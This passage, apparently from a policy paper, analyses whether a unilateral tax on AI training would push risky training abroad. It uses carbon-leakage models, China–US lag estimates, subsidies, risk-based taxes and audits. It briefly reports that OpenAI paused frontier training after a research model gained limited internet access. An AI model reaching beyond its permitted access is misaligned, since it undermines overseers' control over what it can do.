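In every row the follower's speed eventually falls to 0.9, the same as the leader's. A follower that depends heavily on copying slows sooner and stays behind. One that could nearly keep up without copying hardly slows in the first year and eventually catches up. If its speed without copying were above 0.9, it would overtake the leader. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the follower's speed without copying, which nobody has measured.

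### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. CAISI estimates a similar lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag may have shortened recently. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

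scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that estimates of the lag in months depend on how the researcher measures it. Companies release models only every few months, so the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January and another scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 106 in October. The lag is nine months if measured from the January model and three if measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 106 in the second half of April, which gives a lag of about five and a half months.

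Estimates in percentages look much smaller, but they are harder to interpret:

- On a popular site where users vote for the better of two answers, the top American model's lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.
- Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.
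- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put it at around 3 percent in October.

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. Percentage gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy for everyone. On one widely used exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, while Epoch AI still found a lag of months.

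These comparisons all use released models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken about the company's unreleased models, so Chinese developers are further behind the true frontier than the published figures suggest. Only released models matter for distillation, because outsiders can't query the others.

The lag also helps test the claim that a tax would make the United States lose its lead. The following estimates assume that followers copy nothing and keep their full speed, which weakens the case for restraint. If the tax slowed American developers by 10 percent, a seven-month lead would shrink by a tenth of a month every month and last almost six years. If the tax halved their speed, the lead would last 14 months. A moderate tax is therefore unlikely to end the American lead soon, unless AI begins to speed up AI research so much that a small delay leaves the leader far behind.

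### What happened when access tightened in 2026

Two restrictions in 2026 showed how much Chinese developers rely on foreign models and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill, and on November 19 a US rule began requiring licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The News International's *US chip curbs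 and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is also affected.

This is the best evidence that followers depend on leaders, but the details come from unnamed people, who may want to exaggerate the damage or excuse a late product. The release may also have slipped for other reasons. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same week, built on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. If so, Z.ai could make up part of the loss without outside help.

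Blocking distillation lowers c in the model above, so the follower slows immediately. A tax leaves c unchanged and slows the follower more gradually, as the gap narrows. A home government that wanted followers to slow quickly would do better to protect its developers' models than to slow the developers down.

The chip rule led Asian data centers to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7 percent in a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. An American developer trying to avoid a training tax would find more computing capacity available abroad, at a lower price, than a few months earlier.

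### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This 11-day pause is too short to show how rivals respond to restraint. It equals about 5 percent of Chinese developers' average lag behind U.S. developers, and estimates of that lag vary by months. Any model a rival released during the pause came from work begun much earlier. OpenAI's existing models also stayed available, so rivals could keep distilling them.

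An earlier episode gives slightly more evidence about domestic rivals. When OpenAI announced a pause of some of its work in August, Anthropic did not join, arguing that its own safeguards already prevented the behavior that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The frontier companies have signed a joint letter in favor of "pacing" development, but Axios notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

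### Negative leakage in climate policy

Economists have found two ways a carbon tax in one country could lower emissions in others. Kathy Baylis, Don Fullerton and Daniel Karney described the first in *Negative Leakage* (2014). Their model has two regions, a fixed amount of capital that can move between them, and a carbon tax that rises in only one.

The tax makes the taxed region's goods more expensive, so buyers switch to the other region's goods and emissions there rise. But factories in the taxed region also replace carbon with capital, for instance by buying machines that use less fuel. They draw that capital from the other region, which then produces and emits less. For a small tax increase, the change in the untaxed region's emissions is

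a × s × (σ_u − σ_p) × t

Here a is the taxed region's share of all capital, s is carbon's share of its costs, and t is the percentage rise in the price of carbon. The term σ_u measures how easily buyers switch between the two regions' goods, and σ_p measures how easily the taxed factories replace carbon with capital. Leakage is negative, meaning emissions elsewhere fall, when σ_p is larger than σ_u. If a is 0.5, s is 0.1, t is 20 percent and σ_p is 1, emissions elsewhere fall by 0.5 percent when σ_u is 0.5 and rise by 1 percent when σ_u is 2.

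For AI, the equivalent would be American developers replacing taxed training with something scarce that foreign developers also need, which could be researchers or chips. If American developers hired more researchers to get better results from less compute, foreign developers would have fewer. American developers could also use more chips to run models, which is untaxed. But canceled training runs free chips, so foreign developers would end up with fewer only if American developers added more chips for running models than they took away from training. Customers can also switch between AI models easily, which makes σ_u large. So this mechanism probably reduces leakage for AI without making it negative.

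The second mechanism is technology. A carbon tax encourages firms to develop cleaner methods, and firms abroad adopt them. In a 2007 paper, Reyer Gerlagh and Onno Kuik found that even moderate spillovers of this kind could make leakage negative.

A training tax might speed up foreign developers. It would reward home developers for finding ways to get more capability from less compute, and followers would copy those methods. Fuel-saving technology usually cuts emissions when it spreads, but compute-saving technology would let foreign developers train more powerful, and probably more dangerous, models with the same compute. Export controls seem to have had a similar effect on Chinese developers, who responded to scarce chips by training more efficiently. Safety methods that spread abroad would be a closer parallel to clean technology, but a tax on compute does not directly reward anyone for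 developing them.

### Does a lead buy security?

The fear that restraint backfires assumes that a lead is worth having. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks the idea that countries should give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
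3. Getting to the frontier first brings more security than the hurried development takes away.

Abiri thinks all three are wrong. Against the first, he points out that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, yet the performance gap closed. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Against the third, he argues that unregulated models would soon give rivals and terrorists the same dangerous abilities.

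Abiri's argument supports a training tax less than it first appears to. His second point doesn't carry over, because a tax meant to slow training has to cost developers something. His first point supports a tax only if leads vanish quickly because followers copy the leader, so that slowing the leader slows everyone. If followers catch up through their own research, a slower leader just loses its place. Abiri's evidence includes both. The delays of late 2026 also suggest that his account, written in 2025, underrated how much restrictions on chips and models could slow Chinese developers.

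The main reply to Abiri is that even a short lead gives the leader time to work on safety. A country seven months ahead could stop for several months to test its systems and still finish first. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead uses the lead in this way, as does the 12-month pause in Gan's model, during which the leader keeps doing safety research. An ordinary training tax would use up some of the lead without requiring any safety work, though companies that keep racing aren't using their lead for safety either.

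Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether China is racing at all, because it does not yet appear set on building superintelligence. They see three dangers in an American race to build it: a rival could win, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the technology. They recommend unilateral safety efforts as well as cooperation. If they are right, American restraint might make Chinese leaders feel less need to hurry, which would be another route to negative leakage.

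China's leaders have both promoted AI development and warned of its risks. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to seek the lead in core AI technologies, and in 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, apparently to help developers. But in 2025 Xi also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". None of this shows how China would respond to a US tax on AI training.

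### The example with slower followers

In the worked example, the tax removes 100 units of training at home and adds 40 abroad. If a slower American frontier gave foreign developers less to copy, some of their extra runs would no longer be worth the cost, and they would add only 30. The table compares this case with other ways followers might respond. Total risk before the tax was 1,900.

| Followers' response | Foreign training | Foreign risk per unit | Total risk | Risk leakage |
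|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from the slower frontier | 340 | 3 | 1,920 | 120% |
| They add 30 units and not 40 | 330 | 3 | 1,890 | 90% |
| They add 40 units, but all their training is 5 percent less dangerous | 340 | 2.85 | 1,869 | 69% |
| They train 10 units less than before the tax | 290 | 3 | 1,770 | −30% |
| They copy compute-saving methods, and each unit is 5 percent more dangerous | 340 | 3.15 | 1,971 | 171% |

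The second row is enough to make a harmful tax mildly helpful. The tax breaks even if foreign developers give up only about 7 of the 40 extra units, or if they add all 40 but make their training as a whole about 2 percent less dangerous. Leakage becomes negative only if the slower frontier cancels all 40 units, a much larger effect than the 2026 delays suggest for a moderate tax.

Followers might also train more if the model they distill from is weaker. Distillation saves compute, so a developer that gains less from it may need bigger training runs to reach the same ability. Chinese developers short of chips couldn't do this easily, but a well-funded company in the Gulf or Europe could. The extra training might then exceed 40 units even as the follower fell further behind its earlier schedule.

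## What would bring risk leakage below 100 percent?

A government that expects high risk leakage can set a lower tax or try to reduce the leakage. The best tax shrinks as leakage rises and becomes a subsidy above 100 percent, though paying that subsidy is rarely a good idea. A government can reduce leakage by keeping training from reappearing abroad or by making developers more careful. Greater care does more because it lowers the risk of all training, not only the part that moves.

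### The best tax rate for a country acting alone

Suppose one unit of training at home does $10 of expected harm, written v·ρ_H, where v is the money value of a unit of risk. If no training moved abroad, the right tax would be $10 a unit.

To see what leakage changes, take the last unit of training that a tax of t stops. Its developer expected to earn about t from it before tax. If it had expected more, it would have paid the tax and trained anyway. If it had expected less, a smaller tax would have stopped it. Stopping the unit therefore costs the country t. In return, risk falls by ρ_H at home, but foreign developers add L_A units with a risk of ρ_F each. The best rate makes the cost equal to the net gain:

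t = v·ρ_H − v·ρ_F·L_A

Because ρ_F·L_A equals ρ_H·L_R, this is the same as

t = v·ρ_H·(1 − L_R)

| Case | Risk leakage | Best tax per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No training moves | 0 | $10 |
| Little moves | 10 percent | $9 |
| Middle case of the estimates by route | 60 percent | $4 |
| Worked example | 120 percent | −$2 (a subsidy) |

L_R here is the leakage from the last unit stopped, which may be higher than the average. Suppose it rises by 10 percentage points for every dollar of tax. The best tax is then $5, where leakage on the last unit is 50 percent. A government that measured leakage under a $1 tax would find about 10 percent and might set the tax at $9. At that rate, 90 percent of the gain from stopping the last unit would be lost to leakage.

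If the tax also makes home developers more careful, the country gains more from each unit of training it stops. In the worked example, a 5 percent improvement in home developers' care means that losing 100 units of home training lowers home risk by 145 and raises foreign risk by 120. Total risk then falls by 0.25 units per unit of lost training, so the best rate changes from a $2 subsidy to a $2.50 tax.

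A country that counted only the harm to its own people would use a smaller v and so set a smaller tax. But it would switch from a tax to a subsidy at the same point, because a global catastrophe that starts abroad hurts its people as much as one that starts at home.

A government that doesn't know which case applies should set the tax using the average leakage, provided home developers respond to the tax in the same way in each case. If leakage is equally likely to be 10, 60 or 200 percent, the average is 90 percent and the best tax is only $1. A modest chance of very high leakage can therefore remove most of the reason for a tax.

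### What carbon economists worked out

The formula comes from research on pollution that crosses borders. Kortum and Weisbach (2023), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, give the example of American polluters releasing chemicals into Lake Erie, which also harms Canada. Markusen (1975), in *International externalities and optimal tax structures*, modeled two trading countries, one of which acts against pollution that harms both. In his model, that country does best with a full tax on the polluting good, plus a tariff if it imports the good or a subsidy if it exports it.

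A reduced tax is the fallback for a country that can't use tariffs. *Should a Carbon Tax Be Differentiated Across Sectors?* (Hoel 1993, journal version 1996) showed that a country with tariffs on all traded goods should charge every industry the same carbon tax. Without tariffs, it should charge less in carbon-intensive industries that compete internationally. Hoel warned that a government without the information or political freedom to set the right tariffs will probably have trouble setting the right reduced rates too, a warning that also applies to AI.

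Sørensen (2018), in *Energy Taxes and Cost-Effective Unilateral Climate Policy*, derived a rule for power stations that closely matches the one for AI:

carbon tax on power = standard rate × (1 − α·ε)

Here α is the share of the replacement power from abroad that comes from fossil fuels, and ε is how much a foreign fossil plant emits per unit of power compared with a domestic one. So α corresponds to L_A and ε to k. If 60 percent of the replacement power came from fossil plants that emitted twice as much as domestic ones, the country should subsidize its own plants by 20 percent of the standard rate. For other traded goods, Sørensen expects leakage to stay below 100 percent unless energy taxes are much higher at home than abroad.

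Fine-tuning the rate probably matters more for a tax on AI training than for climate policy. *Optimal Emission Pricing in the Presence of International Spillovers* (Böhringer, Lange and Rutherford, 2010) simulated unilateral climate policies for the United States and the EU and found that reduced rates for energy-intensive industries saved little compared with one uniform rate. But most leakage in those simulations came from falling world fuel prices, which industry rates hardly affect, and trade in energy-intensive goods accounted for a small share of emissions. A training tax covers a single industry, and if k is 3, the choice between a rate of $10 and one of $4 or less may determine whether the tax helps.

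Their model also allows a tonne emitted abroad to do more or less harm than a tonne emitted at home, much as k does for training. Efficiency then requires a higher price wherever a tonne does more harm. With k at 3, developers would pay $10 a unit of training at home and $30 abroad, which no country can bring about by taxing only its own developers.

### Should a country subsidize its own careful developers?

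By the formula, the home country in the worked example should pay its developers $2 for each unit they train. This reverses the reasoning for the tax. If a subsidy added 100 units at home and prevented 40 abroad, home risk would rise by 100 and foreign risk would fall by 120, so total risk would fall by 20.

But the gain from such a subsidy is small. Suppose home training changes by 10 units for every dollar of tax or subsidy. A $2 subsidy adds 20 units at home and prevents 8 abroad, so risk falls by 4 units, worth $40. The extra home runs also cost about $20 more than they earn, so the country gains about $20. If foreign developers are only twice as risky as home developers, the same subsidy raises risk by 4 units and the country loses $60. The case for a subsidy is strong only when leakage is far above 100 percent. If foreign developers were ten times as risky, the country would gain $580.

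Whether to pay therefore depends on an estimate of k, and the people estimating it often want it to be high. Home developers hold much of the evidence about care and would receive the money. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates, and warn that AI companies could shape a tax in their own favor. Governments also have reasons to think rivals careless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that China has required security assessments before release since July 2023, and that analysts there have warned that the rules may slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. A Chinese official could cite those rules to argue that American developers are the careless ones and that China should subsidize its own.

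If both countries acted on such reasoning, the result would be worse than if neither did. Suppose the home subsidy adds 100 units at home and prevents 40 abroad, and the foreign country then introduces a subsidy that adds 100 units there and prevents 40 at home. Each country ends up with 60 more units than before. Home risk rises by 60 and foreign risk by 180, so total risk goes from 1,900 to 2,140, even though the home country was right about k. Extra home training also gives foreign developers more to copy. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely.

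Subsidizing training also raises a moral objection. A country that pays for 100 more units of risk at home to prevent 120 abroad is creating danger to reduce the danger that others create. Someone who cares only about total risk will accept that trade. Many people think a government is responsible first for the harm its own policy causes, particularly when the extra risk at home is nearly certain and the reduction abroad is a forecast. If a subsidized run ended in disaster, the government would have paid for that run. The objection is weaker against simply not taxing training.

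A country that finds leakage slightly above 100 percent should therefore set the tax at zero and look for other ways to reduce risk. For example, it could subsidize care instead of training, by paying for safety research, security or outside testing. That lowers risk at home without directly adding training, whatever the value of k. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxing unsafe development and subsidizing safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

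### Keeping training from reappearing abroad

Activity leakage, L_A, is 40 percent in the worked example, and it has to fall below 33 percent for the tax to reduce total risk. A government could try to lower it in several ways.

The taxing country could reduce leakage by persuading others to join. Suppose countries with half of foreign training adopt the same tax and cut their training from 150 units to 135. If the rest of the world replaces 20 percent of the training that all the taxing countries give up, it adds 23 units, and total risk falls to 1,824. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie simulated a Californian carbon market and found that it cuts emissions about a third as much when it exempts out-of-state power producers as when it covers them. For AI, the most important countries to include are those where rivals would expand.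 If only careful countries join and those left out have a risk intensity of 5, replacing 20 percent of the lost training is enough to cancel the benefit at home.

A government could also tax its developers wherever they train, so that they could not avoid the tax by moving a run to Finland. The tax would not apply to foreign rivals, though, and rivals add all 40 units in the worked example, so total risk would stay at 1,920. Like the tax on overseas data centers that President Trump has threatened, it could even do harm if rivals replaced more than a third of the runs that developers canceled.

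Limiting the chips available abroad would restrain rivals directly. When home developers train less, they may buy fewer chips, which lowers the price for everyone else. Kortum and Weisbach study the same problem with fossil fuels. A tax on using fuel lowers its price abroad and a tax on extracting it raises that price, so a country does best by combining the two. For AI, the equivalent of an extraction tax would be a charge on chips when they leave the factory, or a limit on exports. If chip limits kept rivals to 10 extra units instead of 40, total risk would be 1,830. This works only if the country controls the chip supply and rivals are limited by a shortage of chips rather than of customers.

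Finally, the government could charge for foreign AI services at the border, so that foreign developers gain fewer customers from the tax. Kortum and Weisbach cite a review of 25 carbon studies in which leakage averaged 14 percent without border charges and 6 percent with them. In another set of models, border charges cut leakage by about a third. In the worked example, cutting leakage by a third would leave rivals adding 27 units and total risk at 1,880.

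But border charges protect only the home market, and American developers sell worldwide. Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* that a steep rise in the EU's carbon price would cut global emissions by 0.85 percent on its own, by 0.97 percent with a tariff designed to offset leakage, and by 1.28 percent with export subsidies as well. A government may also have no sale to tax when customers download an open model and run it on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for their token tax. They also note that the United States threatened tariffs when European governments taxed digital services.

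### Taxing risk instead of computing power

A tax on computing power is the same however careful the developer is. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*, study a similar problem. A tax on pollution leads firms to pollute less per unit of output, and it raises prices, so customers buy less. A tax on output has only the second effect. In their model, with plausible numbers, introducing a small tax on pollution brings more than twice the benefit of introducing a small tax on output. The gap is wider when firms can easily switch to cleaner methods.

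A tax on risk would be charged on a developer's amount of training multiplied by an estimate of its risk intensity. At $10 for each unit of risk, a developer with an intensity of 0.5 would pay $5 per unit of training and one with an intensity of 1.5 would pay $15. A developer that cut its intensity by 0.1 would save $1 per unit of training.

Charging the full amount would ignore leakage and push out too much training, so the government should refund part of the tax. Each unit stopped at home leads to ρ_F·L_A of extra risk abroad, so the right refund is v·ρ_F·L_A per unit trained. If foreign developers replace 20 percent of lost training and have an intensity of 3, the refund is $6. The next table compares the result with a flat tax of $4, which is the best flat rate if the two developers are the same size and respond equally to the tax.

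| Payment per unit of training | Flat tax on compute | Tax on risk, no refund | Tax on risk, $6 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer (intensity 0.5) | $4 | $5 | −$1 |
| Careless developer (intensity 1.5) | $4 | $15 | $9 |
| Careless developer after improving to 1.0 | $4 | $10 | $4 |
| What the careless developer saves by improving | $0 | $5 | $5 |

The refund grows with the amount of training but doesn't depend on care, so it reduces the incentive to leave while keeping the reward for improving at $5. The average payment is $4, the same as under the flat tax, but the tax now discourages only the careless developer's training. The careful developer receives $1 per unit of training, so the objections to subsidies apply again on a smaller scale. A government could prevent the payment from falling below zero, but then a developer with an intensity below 0.6 would gain nothing by improving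 further.

Sweden has run a similar system for nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, since 1992. The International Energy Agency's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge* describes how larger power and heating plants pay for each kilogram they emit. The government returns the money in proportion to the energy each plant produces, so money moves from plants that emit a lot per unit of energy to cleaner ones.

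Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, note that a refund preserves a tax's incentives only if there are many producers. There are only a few frontier developers. If one did 40 percent of home training, a Swedish-style refund would return 40 cents of every extra dollar it paid in tax, cutting its incentive to take care by 40 percent. Fixing the refund in advance, as in the table, avoids this problem, but the government then has to estimate ρ_F·L_A, and revenue may not cover the refunds.

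A required standard of care would be simpler. Holland (2012), in *Emissions taxes versus intensity standards*, shows that when production can leak abroad, a limit on emissions per unit of output can do better than the best emissions tax. A firm that meets the limit pays nothing for its remaining emissions, so it has less reason to cut production at home. But customers then pay less than the product's full cost to society. *Smart hedging against carbon leakage* (2021) addresses a similar problem that arises when governments give firms free emission permits in proportion to output, and recommends a matching tax on consumption of the product. For AI, that would mean refunding developers for training and charging customers for using AI.

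In the worked example, suppose a tax on risk with a refund lowers home training by 50 units instead of 100, so rivals add 20 units instead of 40. Suppose it also makes each remaining unit of home training 10 percent less dangerous. Home risk then falls to 855 and foreign risk rises to 960, for a total of 1,815 and effective risk leakage of 41 percent. The 10 percent is an assumption, but with this much displacement, an improvement of about 1 percent would keep total risk from rising.

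### What the government would have to verify

Nobody can measure a developer's risk intensity, so the tax would have to depend on evidence of care. Fullerton and colleagues describe two possible models. Swedish plants without measuring equipment are taxed on an assumed emission rate that is higher than the typical one, which gives them a reason to install the equipment. German firms pay 75 percent less for polluting water if they show that they meet specific technology standards. Similarly, a tax on AI training could assume a high risk intensity for developers that haven't been audited, and give discounts for precautions that outsiders have checked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering safety reports.

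The checking would have to go well beyond the tests that developers publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors need to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They define four levels of assurance:

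- Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a fuller view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

A tax on risk could therefore start only in a rough form, with modest discounts that grow as audits improve. Its revenue could pay the auditors, who would then depend less on the companies they audit. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. A 0.1 percent charge on $10 billion of training spending would raise the same amount.

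Developers would try to get the discount without doing the work. Faivre and Cen warn that a firm may satisfy a safety benchmark while changing little about its underlying risk. An undeserved discount has much the same effect as a lower tax, which is a loss if leakage is below 100 percent and a small gain if it is above. The bigger danger is that developers hide problems. Fullerton and colleagues point out that a tax on hazardous waste can do harm if firms respond by dumping it illegally. Similarly, a developer whose bill rose after every reported incident would have an incentive not to report any. The government could weaken that incentive by charging more for concealed incidents than for promptly reported ones.

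Governments could leave the pricing to insurers by requiring developers to insure against the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a broad requirement would do little about catastrophes, because insurers would almost certainly exclude them if the law let them. Developers' own incentives to take care are most distorted for these risks. To affect catastrophic risk, the requirement would have to cover it explicitly.

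### Making foreign developers more careful

Lowering ρ_F reduces the risk from all foreign training, not only the part that moved because of the tax. If ρ_F fell from 3 to 2 in the worked example, foreign risk would drop from 1,020 to 680 and total risk from 1,920 to 1,580. Of the 340 units of risk saved, 300 come from training that was already abroad before the tax and 40 from training the tax added.

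With the same change, the tax would also lower total risk by 20, from 1,600 to 1,580, instead of raising it by 20. Risk leakage would fall to 2 × 40, or 80 percent, and the best rate would go from a subsidy of $2 to a tax of $2. But the change in care would reduce risk far more than the tax, just as spreading Hawaii's turtle-safe gear would save far more turtles than moving the fishing back.

A one-third cut in risk is large but conceivable. If each grade point in the AI Safety Index halves the risk, the average foreign company would have to raise its score from 0.64 to about 1.2, slightly below Meta's 1.32.

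Governments and developers can spread safer practices without anyone's permission by publishing safety methods and tests for dangerous abilities. Other steps, such as joint testing, help with protecting models against theft, and recognition of each other's audits, need cooperation. At $10 per unit of risk, the cut from 3 to 2 would be worth $3,400 to the home country, more than three times the tax's benefit if no training moved. The country could therefore afford to pay for some of this work.

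A taxing country can also give foreign developers a financial reason to train more carefully. It could lower its border charge, or allow more chip exports, for developers that pass an audit. These benefits have to go to individual companies. Campolmi and colleagues note that when the EU charges importers according to the exporting country's average emissions, foreign firms have less reason to become cleaner. They also warn that a firm with several plants can send the output of its cleanest plants to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. A foreign developer could likewise sell Americans a carefully trained model and keep training carelessly for other markets, so the audit would have to cover every model it trains.

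Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader that is far enough ahead gains by sharing some of its technology with the follower in return for the follower leaving the race. Such a deal would lower foreign training as well as foreign risk, but someone would have to check that the follower had stopped.

Sharing safety methods can backfire if they also make models more capable or useful, since foreign developers might then train more. In the example, foreign training would have to grow by half, from 340 to 510 units, to cancel the whole benefit. A faster race could also cancel part of the benefit. If it canceled about 30 percent, as in Gan's model, total risk would be about 1,680, still below 1,920. A more likely failure is that foreign developers adopt the safety documents without changing their practices, in which case risk would not fall.

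### Comparing the measures

The measures differ in how much each could plausibly achieve, so the first comparison applies the same 10 percent cut to each. In the worked example, total risk after the tax is 1,920. The cut lowers this total by 12 when applied to activity leakage, by 90 when applied to home intensity, and by 102 when applied to foreign intensity. Activity leakage has a much smaller effect because it involves only the 40 units that reappear abroad.

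The next table collects the illustrations, some of which rest on more ambitious assumptions than others.

| Measure | Assumed result | Total risk | It could make matters worse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone | 100 units lost at home, 40 added abroad | 1,920 | leakage is above 100 percent, as here |
| Subsidy for home training | 100 units added at home, 40 prevented abroad | 1,880 | k is lower than thought, or other countries do the same |
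| More countries join | Half of foreign training covered | 1,824 | the least careful countries stay out |
| Tax developers wherever they train | No change, as rivals add all 40 units | 1,920 | rivals replace over a third of canceled runs |
| Limit chips abroad | Rivals add 10 units | 1,830 | rivals learn to train more with fewer chips |
| Charge at the border | Rivals add 27 units | 1,880 | other countries retaliate |
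| Tax risk, with a refund | Less displacement, home care 10 percent better | 1,815 | developers hide incidents |
| Spread safety practice | Foreign intensity falls from 3 to 2 | 1,580 | the methods also add capability |

A country can, on its own, tax its developers wherever they train, publish safety methods and start charging for risk, though the quality of audits limits how precisely it can set the charge. Chip limits are realistic only for the United States and the few allies that make chips or chipmaking equipment. Border charges suit large markets, because a developer can ignore a small one. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition would also be harder to bully than a single country, and cite the EU, which passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

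Widening the tax to more countries is probably the hardest option, since the countries that would gain the most training by staying out have the least reason to join. But the potential gain is large. Campolmi and colleagues estimate that if the United States joined the EU, Britain and Canada in a common carbon price, global emissions would fall six times as much as if the EU acted alone.

A government that doesn't know whether leakage is above 100 percent could begin with audits and shared safety methods, which should lower risk at any plausible value of k. Audits would also give it better evidence about how careful its own developers are, which would help it estimate k before choosing a tax rate. If the tax on risk and the spread of safety practices both worked as assumed in the table, total risk would fall to 1,495.

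The order also matters because k rises when home developers become more careful and foreign ones don't, even though total risk falls. If home intensity dropped to 0.5 while foreign intensity stayed at 3, k would be 6, and a flat tax on computing power would raise total risk once activity leakage passed 17 percent. A country that makes its own developers more careful should therefore lower or drop its flat tax, unless foreign developers have also become more careful.
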